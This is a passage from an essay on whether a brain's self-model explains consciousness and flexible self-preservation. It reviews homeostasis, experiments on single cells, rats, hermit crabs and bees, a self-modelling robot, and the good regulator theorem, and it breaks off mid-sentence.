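# Consciousness and the sense of self: does a self-model explain how organisms preserve themselves flexibly?

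## The claim and the terms it needs

Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that an organism is conscious because its brain maintains a model of the organism, and that this model helps the organism stay alive in ways that fixed responses to stimuli cannot. The proposal connects the philosophical question of why experience exists with the biological question of how an organism survives in changing surroundings.

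A woman with an infected tooth wakes at four in the morning in a warm bed. Nothing hurts, because the painkiller she took at midnight is still working. She knows it will wear off within the hour and that the tablets are in the cold kitchen, so she gets up. Everything she can feel at that moment favours staying in bed, but she acts on how she expects her body to feel in an hour and on what she knows it can do, such as find the stairs in the dark. This is a small example of flexible self-preservation, which means staying alive by choosing among actions according to current needs and expected consequences, including in situations never met before. A toothache rarely kills anyone, but the same ability leads a traveller to fill a water bottle before crossing a desert. According to the hypothesis, she can do this because her brain contains a representation of her. The hypothesis also holds that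 this representation has something to do with why the bed feels warm to her at all, which is much harder to defend than the claim about her actions.

### Consciousness and its neighbours

Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences at all. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's widely used formula, quoted in *The View From Inside* (Lewis, 2026), a creature is conscious if and only if there is "something that it is like" to be it. Sensitivity to the world is not enough. The Venus flytrap and the phone camera, both mentioned in the survey *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025), respond to their surroundings, but there is little reason to think that either feels anything.

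Consciousness differs from wakefulness, because dreams are experiences that people have while asleep. Outward responsiveness is also a poor guide to consciousness. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* that some patients with brain damage remain aware although they respond to nobody. In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) set a low threshold for experience. They describe an experiment in which researchers woke anaesthetised macaques by stimulating the central lateral thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The animals reacted to pain and other stimuli but could not manage tasks that demand focused attention, and they returned to their anaesthetised state as soon as the stimulation stopped. Newen and Montemayor count this condition as a basic form of consciousness. The behaviour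 alone cannot show that they are right, because an animal can pull away from a pinprick before feeling it, or without feeling it at all.

Self-consciousness, in the reflective sense, is awareness of oneself as oneself. Newen and Montemayor illustrate it by distinguishing wanting to go to Hamburg next weekend from being aware that one wants to. They also cite a test that needs no language. Monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either try to pick it out from four for a large reward or decline the test for a small one. After long delays they tended to decline, which suggests that they could tell when their memory had faded. Few people doubt that dogs have perceptual experiences, but Cleeremans and colleagues find no convincing evidence that dogs reflect on themselves, and people may stop doing so when a task absorbs them. These cases count against any theory that makes all experience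 depend on reflection. Defenders of the self-model usually have a less demanding kind of self-awareness in mind. Thomas Metzinger begins from a layer of it that precedes concepts and language (Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*).

Most researchers think that intelligence can also exist without experience. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but Cleeremans and colleagues think the program experienced nothing when it won. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, make a similar judgement about bacteria, whose responses are intelligent in terms of survival even though bacteria do not represent their own situation. They are responding to Arthur Reber, who thinks that every cell can be conscious. Nobody has a direct test that would settle the disagreement.

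### Keeping a body within its limits

Homeostasis is the business of keeping bodily variables such as temperature within survivable limits by correcting deviations. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word. When a person stands up, for instance, a reflex quickly adjusts heart rate and the tension of the blood vessels to steady blood pressure, an example that *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* (2025) uses. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, later described such processes as feedback loops. In the simplest version the strength of the correction is

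*u* = *k*(*x*\* − *x*),

where *x* is the current value, *x*\* the desired one, and *k* a constant that fixes how hard the body pushes back. The correction is zero until something has already gone wrong. A single loop also looks after a single variable, while, as *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022) stresses, an animal has many needs whose urgency keeps shifting.

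Allostasis is regulation in which the organism anticipates a deviation and acts before it occurs. *Stratodynamics* (2026) traces the term to a 1988 chapter by Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer. Its examples include the rise in cortisol before waking and the release of insulin, which can begin at the sight or smell of food, before any sugar has reached the blood. In the formula, a predicted value replaces *x*, and the target *x*\* can also change. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, notes that heart rate and blood pressure may depart from their usual range while an animal flees a predator, whereas the body keeps core temperature and blood acidity within tighter limits.

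The woman with the tooth practises allostasis when she fetches her tablets. A body that releases insulin at the smell of bread does too, but this response requires only an inborn or learned trigger, not a choice. Anticipation alone is therefore weak evidence of flexible self-preservation.

Any regulation of this kind needs information from inside the body. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, hunger and breath. Much of this information travels through the vagus nerve, which links the brain to the heart, lungs and gut. In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) report that about 80 per cent of the nerve's fibres carry signals to the brain. They are most interested in the interoceptive states that people feel, such as thirst, because people who feel thirsty know what to look for. But interoception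 can also happen without experience, since the reflex that steadies blood pressure works even though people do not feel their blood pressure from moment to moment.

### Self-models, and two senses of "self"

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own body, states and abilities, which it uses to predict and control them. The model need not be a picture, let alone a little person in the head. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, gave the example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. Its pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea, but they combine oscillations in the same way as the tide does, so the machine's output matches the water level. Craik suggested that the nervous system contains a "small-scale model" of the world and of the organism's own possible actions, which lets the organism try out an action with little effort before taking it.

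Phantom limbs illustrate the notion. Metzinger describes Philip, a patient of the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, who still felt his missing left arm, but as frozen in place. Ramachandran had him put his right hand into a box with a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where his left hand would have been, and try to move both arms together. Philip felt the missing arm move, but it froze again when he closed his eyes. Because he had no left arm, the change was in his brain's representation of one.

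Pivovarov (2026), in *TEVSER*, defines a system's self-representation as the complete set of models belonging to all its regulators. By this definition even a single cell has one, though Pivovarov ascribes experience only to higher levels of organisation. A definition this wide makes it nearly true by stipulation that self-preservation needs a self-model. The narrower definition above, which requires a system to predict its own states and abilities, leaves that question open.

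"Self" is ambiguous too. The bodily self is the sense of owning this body, being located where it is, and being the one who moves it. The narrative self is the person as memory and biography present them, with a name, a past and plans. A patient with somatoparaphrenia may insist that a leg is not their own and still know who they are and where they grew up. Getting to the kitchen in the dark draws mainly on the bodily self, while remembering last night's pain and resolving not to repeat it draws partly on the narrative self. A drug or an illness could disturb either one and leave the other largely intact, so a report that "my self disappeared" means little unless we know which self the person meant.

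### Three claims

The hypothesis bundles together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

- Claim A: a self-model is what makes flexible self-preservation possible.
- Claim B: having such a self-model is what being conscious consists in, or at least something that being conscious requires.
- Claim C: consciousness evolved because it serves survival in this way.

A four-legged robot shows how A can be true and B false. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes the robot, which has no fixed model of its own shape. It makes an arbitrary movement, and its software generates 15 candidate models of its body that could explain the sensor readings. The software then picks the movement for which the models' predictions differ most, the robot performs it, and the software uses the new data to improve the models. Once they converge, the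 software uses the most accurate one to plan a way of walking. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the robot repeated this process and learned to limp.

The robot had no life to preserve. If engineers gave a successor a battery to keep charged and a model of its own charge, and it kept itself running for years in places nobody had prepared it for, that would be good evidence for A. But the machine might still feel nothing when the battery ran low, and in that case being conscious would not consist in having a self-model. The weaker version of B could still be true, because a self-model could be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient. An experience that occurred without a self-model would refute both versions of B. It would not refute A, because the woman would still have needed a model of her own body to get to the kitchen.

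Metzinger does not always keep these matters separate. He writes that people need a *conscious* self-model on waking to produce "complex, flexible and adaptive behavior", but a few pages later he presents the limping robot as proof that a self-model can be entirely unconscious. The two statements are compatible if human flexibility goes far beyond finding a new gait, but then we still need an explanation of what consciousness adds to the self-model, and the robot example doesn't provide one.

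The idea grew out of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. Craik had already tied the inner model to survival in 1943, five years before Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published their "good regulator" theorem, and claimed on the strength of it that nothing can control a system well unless it models what it controls. From the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that consciousness originates in feelings of the body's condition, while Metzinger described the sense of being someone as the content of a self-model. Newer versions include Deane's, formulated within active inference, a theory on which organisms perceive and act so that their sensations match what their internal model expects. Another, *Why is anything conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024), starts from the naturally selected organism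 and how it sorts sensory information by whether that information is good or bad for the organism.

### What would count as evidence

Behavioural and engineering experiments can test claim A without anyone deciding who is conscious. Researchers can damage or remove a self-model and see whether flexible behaviour fails while reflexes survive, or compare machines that have a self-model with machines that lack one. The obvious alternative to a self-model is trial and error. Earlier robots could try to recover from injury that way, but they might need hundreds of thousands of movements, and Bongard told Scientific American that a robot making so many may damage itself further or fall off a cliff. This favours a modest reading of A, that a self-model makes flexibility practical for a body that can break, but it does not rule out other mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour.

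The relevant cases for claim B are those in which experience and the self seem to separate. *Losing Ourselves* (2020) lists depersonalisation (a condition in which people feel detached from themselves), meditation and psychedelic drugs. Some of these produce ego dissolution, a reported weakening or loss of the sense of being a self distinct from the world. Metzinger accepts that selfless experiences occur. They are weaker evidence against B than they seem, because a person who reports no *experience* of a self may still have had an unconscious self-model. Systems with a self-model but no experience would also be useful cases, if anyone could identify them with confidence. Experiments have offered limited help so far. Cleeremans and colleagues cite a review by Yaron and others which found that only 15 per cent of experiments bearing on theories of consciousness ended up challenging one, and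 that only 35 per cent were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions.

Claim C is about history, so current usefulness does not establish it. Fitch and colleagues draw a comparison with feathers, which dinosaurs had before any animal flew with them. They report wide agreement that consciousness makes cognition more flexible, but natural selection can favour experience only if experience affects what animals do. The evidence therefore has to come from comparing species, and it has to distinguish between the possibilities that Newen and Montemayor list: consciousness may be an adaptation, an inseparable part of another adaptation, or a useless by-product. If being conscious is the same thing as having a self-model, selection for the model was selection for consciousness. But if consciousness only requires a self-model, A and B could both be true and experience could still be a by-product.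 *Consciousness at sea* (2025) warns against treating the by-product view as the default when adaptive explanations fail, because that view needs its own developmental account linking the by-product to the trait that selection favoured.

LeDoux (2025) argues in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* that the answer may also differ between kinds of consciousness. He and Damasio disagree about the kind that matters most for the hypothesis, the feeling of bodily need. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* (2026), a discussion of LeDoux's book of that name, compares their accounts. In Damasio's account, animals regulate themselves better because they feel hunger and thirst. LeDoux describes much the same signalling between brain and viscera without mentioning feelings. If his description is complete, natural selection could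 not have favoured feeling for helping to regulate the body.

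## Staying alive by reflex, habit and learning

Claim A, that a self-model makes flexible self-preservation possible, matters only if simpler mechanisms fall short, and they can do a lot. Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) point out in *Embodied cognition and circular causality* that living things are fragile and run down unless they keep taking in energy and repairing themselves. Bacteria have coped with both problems for more than three billion years without a nervous system.

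Vernon and colleagues borrow Mark Bickhard's distinction between self-maintaining and recursively self-maintaining systems. A self-maintaining system contributes to the conditions it depends on. A candle flame does this because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but the flame has no alternative when the wax runs out. A recursively self-maintaining system has several ways of keeping itself going and switches between them as conditions change. Organisms do this all the time, but researchers disagree about how much machinery it requires.

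### Loops and single cells

Two homeostatic loops are enough to produce some switching between responses. A mammal sweats when its temperature rises above one threshold and shivers when its temperature falls below another, and neither loop contains a representation of the mammal.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food with hardly more than this. It swims straight for about a second (a run), then tumbles briefly and sets off in a random new direction. Chemical changes in its receptors lag a few seconds behind the sugar concentration outside, so the cell carries a trace of the recent past. In simplified form, its rate of tumbling is

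*λ* = *λ*₀ − *a*(*c* − *c̄*),

where *c* is the concentration now, *c̄* the average over the last few seconds, *λ*₀ the usual rate and *a* a constant. When the concentration is rising, tumbles become rarer and the run lasts longer. The bacterium therefore drifts towards the sugar, although it never steers.

*Paramecium*, a much larger single cell, backs away from obstacles. According to *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*, its reaction grows with the stimulus. A weak touch makes the cell turn slightly, a stronger one makes it swim backwards first, and a very strong one can make it retreat a long way and turn in a full circle. Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist Jacques Loeb held that all the behaviour of such creatures consisted of tropisms, his term for forced reactions to stimuli such as light and chemicals. According to *Reconsidering the evidence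 for learning in single cells*, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings disagreed, and his best evidence came from *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism.

*Stentor* anchors itself to algae and sweeps food into its mouth with beating hairs called cilia. In 1906 Jennings reported that when he kept irritating one, it bent away, then altered the beat of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Two researchers later failed to replicate this, and the finding fell into disrepute. However, they had been unable to obtain Jennings's species, *S. roeseli*, and had used a related one that prefers to swim. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to *S. roeseli*. They squirted plastic beads at individual cells through a fine needle and filmed their responses.

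Few cells went through the whole sequence, but the responses tended to occur in order. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent away or altered their cilia. In 40 of the 44 cases where a cell showed both a contraction and one of the milder responses, the milder one came first. The share of cells still attached after *k* contractions fell as *e*^(−0.689*k*), so each contraction led to detachment with a probability of 1 − *e*^(−0.689), or about one half. Because this probability stays the same from one contraction to the next, the cell does not have to count its contractions.

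Dexter and colleagues call this decision-making, because the same cell responds differently to similar stimulation. But their bead suspension contained sodium azide, a poison, which they concede may have built up over several squirts. The cells may therefore have been reacting more strongly to a stronger stimulus, as *Paramecium* does. Even if the stimulus did not get stronger, the simplest mechanism that could explain the behavior is an internal variable that repeated irritation moves through a few settings, and that leaves the last one at random. Such a variable holds a little of the cell's history, but no information about its body or what its body can do.

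Habituation is the opposite process, in which an organism responds less and less to a repeated, harmless stimulus. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes it in *Stentor* and in the slime mould *Physarum*, which learns to ignore unpleasant chemicals and can pass the change on to another slime mould by fusing with it. A response strength that drops with each stimulus and recovers with rest is enough to explain habituation. Habituation saves energy but carries some risk, because the next stimulus of the same kind may be dangerous.

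### Conditioning and habit

Habituation concerns one stimulus at a time, whereas in conditioning an animal learns that one event predicts another. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies avoid an odour after a single pairing with an electric shock, and still avoid it a day later. This helps the fly survive, because it can leave before the shock arrives. Some theorists take an open-ended form of conditioning, called unlimited associative learning, as a marker of consciousness, but ordinary conditioning needs only very simple mechanisms.

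Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, set out the standard formal account, temporal-difference learning. The animal stores a value *V* for each cue, which estimates the reward to come. When the next event arrives, the error in that estimate is

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next cue) − *V*(this cue),

where *r* is the reward just received and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The stored value then moves a small step in the direction of the error. After enough repetitions the cue carries a good estimate, and the animal can approach or avoid it at once. Modellers call this a cached value, since the animal looks it up and does not work it out afresh. A cached value is only a quantity. A cue for water and a cue for food can carry the same one, and nothing in it indicates which need the reward would meet.

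Habits store the results of past learning about actions, much as cached values do for cues. When a rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, the classic stimulus-response account holds that the pellet only strengthens the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rat need not expect any outcome when it presses again. Much of what people do on the way to work is probably like this. Habits are quick and leave attention free for other things, but they work well only while the learned action is still the right one.

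### Where stimulus and response come apart

A pure stimulus-response system maps each stimulus to a response: *response* = *f*(*stimulus*). It fails when the best response to a stimulus depends on the body's state. Bread is worth walking to if an animal is hungry, but not if it is full. The pleasantness of a stimulus also changes with the body's needs, which physiologists call alliesthesia. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives warmth as one example, since it is more rewarding to someone who is cold.

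Treating the state of the body as one more stimulus, so that *response* = *f*(*stimulus*, *bodily state*), is an easy repair, but it requires a very large table of responses. Five needs with ten levels each make 100,000 bodily states, and each state may require its own response to each thing the animal meets. An animal that learns by trial and error can fill in only the entries for combinations it has experienced. When either the state or the situation is new, the entry is blank or, worse, holds a response that suited a different occasion.

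Experimenters can therefore test the account by training an animal and then changing its body or the value of its food. They look at what it does the first time it meets the old cue or lever, before it can learn anything new.

### Devalued food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported the best-known test of this kind in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Later they let one group eat pellets and then made those rats ill with an injection of lithium chloride. A control group had both the pellets and the illness, but at separate times. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered pellets, and those that had fallen ill after eating pellets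 pressed it less than the controls.

If the lever simply triggered pressing, the two groups should have pressed equally, because pressing had never led to anything bad. The simplest mechanism that explains the result combines a record that pressing brings pellets with a value for the pellets that illness can change. This is a model of a small part of the world, and it includes the rat only in the sense that the value is a value for the rat. Rats do not always use this model. Adams later found that after much longer training they kept pressing for the devalued food, as expected if pressing had become a habit.

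The way the value gets updated bears directly on claim A. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar solution. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the others did the reverse. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after their session with sugar. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats poisoned straight away performed the *second* action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar, and half of them then had a chance to taste it again. Those rats cut back on the first action too. It seems that a rat has to taste the sugar again and find that it now dislikes it before it cuts back on an action some way removed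 from the reward. Robert Rescorla had found devaluation without any re-tasting, and Balleine and colleagues suspect that the actions in his apparatus were close enough to the food to make re-tasting unnecessary.

Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself, as the essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* recounts. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, then later drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He felt queasy only when he came within sight of the stalls.

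The same essay describes an experiment that counts against rats having much of a self-model, at least for this purpose. Hungry rats learned that a lever produced sugar-water and a chain produced food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had previously drunk the sugar-water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. An animal that could predict what a drink would do for its own thirst should not need that experience. The rats' actions here depended on what they had already experienced, though one failed test does not show that they have no self-model.

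### Salt that rats had learned to hate

After that result, the rats' behaviour in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) is surprising. The researchers put 12 rats, one by one, in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then delivered a 9 per cent salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater and disgusted the rats. They learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A different lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing.

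After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state these animals had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out, but no salt followed. The rats went straight to the lever, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down over ten times more than on any earlier day. They did this even though the salt solution had always tasted horrible to them. They hardly approached the lever that predicted nothing, and their interest in the sugar lever did not change. When their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, although they still had not tasted the strong solution again.

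Cached values cannot explain this. The stored value of the salt lever was strongly negative, and temporal-difference learning could have raised it only gradually, through repeated pleasant tastes. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a small addition, a factor *κ* that depends on the state of the body at the moment when the animal meets the cue. In the version meant for cases like this one, the cue's pull is roughly

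*V* + log *κ*.

In the ordinary state *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. In their simulation a cue for intense salt has a learned value of −1.3, so the cue becomes attractive once *κ* exceeds *e*^1.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying *V* by *κ* would not work, because a positive factor cannot make a negative value positive. The factor also has to act on the salt lever and not on the other two. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever must have evoked a memory of the *taste*, and that the rats' brains revalued that taste in their new condition.

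So the simplest sufficient mechanism is a learned link from lever to saltiness, a signal of low sodium, and an inborn rule that saltiness is good when sodium is low. Recordings from rats' dopamine neurons fit this mechanism. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt lowered the neurons' activity under normal conditions, but after sodium depletion it raised their activity above the peaks that sugar had produced. Other models reproduce salt appetite with equally simple mechanisms. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds the body's state to a simple utility function, while *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a learning agent a drive that tracks its distance from homeostasis. A measurement of sodium is information about the animal, but it is not a self-model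 in the sense used here, because it doesn't predict what the body will need or be able to do.

Salt deficiency was novel to these rats but not to their ancestors. Wild animals often run short of salt, and the shortage can kill, so we would expect natural selection to have built in the rule. According to the essay on the two kinds of experiment, they differ because the inborn circuits receive a signal that salt is imminent, but no comparable signal that a lever several steps away from a drink will eventually relieve thirst. Robinson and Berridge note that salt-depleted rats in earlier experiments failed to work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. In their own experiment, the rats could seek salt at once because a cue was in front of them.

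### Shells, shocks and hot sugar

Salt appetite involves one need, but most animals have to balance several competing needs. Two experiments show how finely invertebrates can do this.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and hardly ever abandon one without another to move into. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs were in a species of shell that hermit crabs prefer, and others were in a less preferred one. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a review of this research by Elwood (2025), reports that each shocked crab received ten 8-volt shocks, 20 seconds apart. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left the preferred kind. Most stayed in their shells, but when the experimenters offered a new shell 20 seconds after the last shock, shocked crabs approached it sooner, inspected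 it less and were more likely to move in than unshocked crabs.

In a companion experiment, Appel and Elwood measured the strength of this preference by raising the voltage step by step until the crabs came out. Crabs left the preferred shells at 17.7 volts on average and the others at 14.99. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, adds that the type of shell made no difference to the voltage at which a crab first flinched. The flinch therefore looks like a reflex, but the departure doesn't. In a later test, 95 per cent of crabs left their shells in plain water and 41 per cent in water that smelled of a predator. A strong dose of harmless odour also kept crabs inside, so they may have been responding partly to the strength of the smell.

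*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 41 bumblebees, tested one at a time, had to choose between avoiding heat and getting sugar. Each bee had four feeders marked by colour. Two always held 40 per cent sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. After the bees had foraged at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C, which is hot enough to be harmful. When all four feeders held the same solution, the share of feeding at the heated pair fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees accepted the heat. Bees cannot judge unscented sugar without tasting it, but their landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last, so they had evidently learned to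 choose feeders by colour or position. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the trade-off takes place in the brain and not merely in the sense organs.

What is the least that would produce this behaviour? For a crab, a weighted sum and a threshold will do:

leave if *w*₁ × *shock* − *w*₂ × *shell quality* − *w*₃ × *predator smell* > *θ*.

Explaining why the crabs were later quicker to change shells also requires a lasting drop in the value they place on their current shell; a follow-up experiment still found effects after 24 hours. A bee needs two learned values for each colour, one for sugar and one for heat, and it goes where the total is higher. Neither mechanism includes a model of the animal. The bee experiment varied only the feeders and not the bee's own state, so it tests how bees weigh memories rather than how they match their behaviour to bodily need.

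Elwood and Gibbons, who were interested in pain, argue that a reflex should be the same whatever else is at stake, so an animal that weighs avoiding a shock against keeping a shell is doing more than reflexes allow. That seems right, and both treat their results as consistent with pain, not proof of it. Elwood also suggests that making the best of a poor situation requires some ability to predict, but the weighted sum shows that it doesn't have to. LeDoux would add that neither the weighing nor the escape requires feeling.

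### A scale of flexibility

These cases can be ordered by how much the mechanism has to contain.

| What the response depends on | Example | What the mechanism needs |
|---|---|---|
| The present stimulus, or its recent change | Sweating; a bacterium's run and tumble | A sensor and a rule |
| How often the stimulus has occurred | *Stentor*; habituation | An internal variable that shifts with use |
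| What has followed the stimulus or action before | Flies avoiding an odour; a rat's habit | Stored values or stimulus-response links |
| Several stimuli or memories at once | Hermit crabs; bumblebees | Weights that put them on one scale |
| What the body lacks now | Salt-depleted rats | A memory of what the cue stands for, and a gauge of the need |
| What the action will bring about | Rats with devalued pellets | A model of consequences, with current values |
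| How one's own body will be, and what it will be able to do | The woman fetching her tablets | A self-model |

This order is approximate. A crab may weigh avoiding a shock against keeping its shell without having learned anything. The salt-depleted rats and the lever-pressing rats are flexible in different ways, and neither is clearly more flexible. Simpler mechanisms also persist when more elaborate ones evolve, so the same person can flinch, follow a habit and plan for the night. In *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, Cisek (2021) proposes that our ancestors' brains accumulated parallel control systems, each for particular kinds of action, which compete to control behaviour.

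### Can weighing signals do everything?

A sceptic about claim A can argue that if a weighted sum explains what the crabs and the bees do, perhaps a larger one, with more signals and weights, explains everything, including what the woman with the tooth does. A self-model then adds nothing to the explanation. Trade-offs do not require much of a brain. Gibbons and colleagues cite a study of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The study traced the regulation of a choice between conflicting alternatives to two receptor proteins in a single type of neuron.

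One could defend claim A by saying that the weights are already a self-model, but then the claim would be true of anything that regulates itself at all. A shell is worth 2.7 volts to a hermit crab because the crab has a soft abdomen, so a fact about its body is built into its behaviour. By the same reasoning, a thermostat's setting would be a model of the house.

A better reply is that the weights come from evolution, which can set them for conditions that recurred over many generations, and from learning, which can set them for conditions the animal has met. In the woman's case, any sensible weighting of what she can feel at that moment keeps her in bed. If she had been through many such nights, the time since her last tablet might have become a cue, and conditioning would get her to the kitchen. But suppose it is her first night with this drug, and she has only a leaflet that gives the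 duration of its effect. No weight exists for this situation, so she has to work out how her body will feel in an hour. The result can then enter the weighing like any other signal. On this view, a self-model supplies inputs to the weighing and does not replace it.

The sceptic can rightly answer that a large enough set of weights could imitate any single choice, but only once somebody knows which choice to imitate. The two accounts make different predictions about new situations. If animals only weigh signals, they should go wrong when an action's value depends on a future bodily state that neither they nor their ancestors have dealt with, whereas if they use a self-model for predictive control, they should often get it right. The salt experiment does not meet this test, because the rats already needed salt and so had their ancestors. The experiment with thirsty rats comes closer, but the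 rats were already thirsty, and those without the relevant experience failed.

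## A self-model as a predictor of the body's needs

Experiments on animals have not settled claim A, and some theorists have looked for a proof instead. If anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of it, then an organism that regulates its own body well must contain a model of that body. Claim A would then follow just from the fact that the organism stays alive. The best-known attempt to prove the premise is more than fifty years old, and it proves much less than its title states.

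### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe control with three sets of events. *S* contains everything that can happen in the system under control, *R* everything the regulator can do, and *Z* the outcomes, each of which results from one event in *S* together with one in *R*. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, *S* covers the movements of bird and gun, *R* the activity in the hunter's brain, and *Z* the hits and misses. Success means making the outcomes as uniform as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by the entropy of the outcomes,

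*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z* and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is zero if the same thing always happens, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator keeps it as low as the situation allows.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*, with exactly one action for each state of the system. Suppose that a regulator takes different actions in the same state, and that they lead to different outcomes. Taking the action with the more common outcome more often would make that outcome even more common. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its actions in a given state only if they all lead to the same outcome, and it would be simpler if it always took one of them. Conant and Ashby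 call the result a model because the regulator's actions are the system's states mapped through *h*. They conclude that the brain, in so far as it is an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

A mapping from states to actions is a very modest model. It has the same form as the rule *response* = *f*(*stimulus*), so a well-tuned reflex satisfies the theorem without predicting anything. The mapping might even assign the same action to every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. The entropy criterion is also odd for an organism, because a regulator that always let the body cool to exactly the same lethal temperature would score as well as one that held it at 37 °C.

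Conant and Ashby's remarks about cows are more relevant to claim A than their theorem is. In ordinary homeostasis, when a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cause of the coming heat loss. Conant and Ashby consider the first kind of regulation, by error, primitive and inferior because it can never remove the error entirely, and they think higher organisms have evolved towards the second kind, by cause. Physiologists would now call this second kind allostasis, but like the release of insulin at the smell of bread, it needs only a trigger.

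Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the 1970 theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby conceded that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary. Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that covers all good regulators. They consider an agent with internal states *x* in an environment with states *y*, and a set of acceptable combinations of the two, such as those in which the agent's temperature is survivable. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a group that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret an agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states *y* that go with *x* in that group. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and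 receives new signals.

The theorem is so general because it allows trivial beliefs. A doorstop regulates the position of a door, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective eliminating suspects has beliefs that follow the evidence closely, and many organisms fall in between. Anything that stays alive, including *E. coli*, has a model in this sense, and it is a model of the environment even when the organism is regulating its own temperature. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer decides where the agent ends. If the observer draws the boundary around the brain, the body counts as part of the environment, and the beliefs are about the body. The result is a self-model of sorts, but it depends on that choice of boundary, and its beliefs may still be as trivial as the doorstop's.

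### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues have a stronger result about agents that can do many things, not just keep one thing steady. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. These probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can reach every state from every other and see which state it is in. It receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer. The agent may be imperfect, with a failure rate *δ*, which means that its chance of reaching any goal up to depth *n* is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

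Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can present such an agent with goals and observe its choices can work out the probabilities of its environment. Writing *P* for *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*), the error is at most

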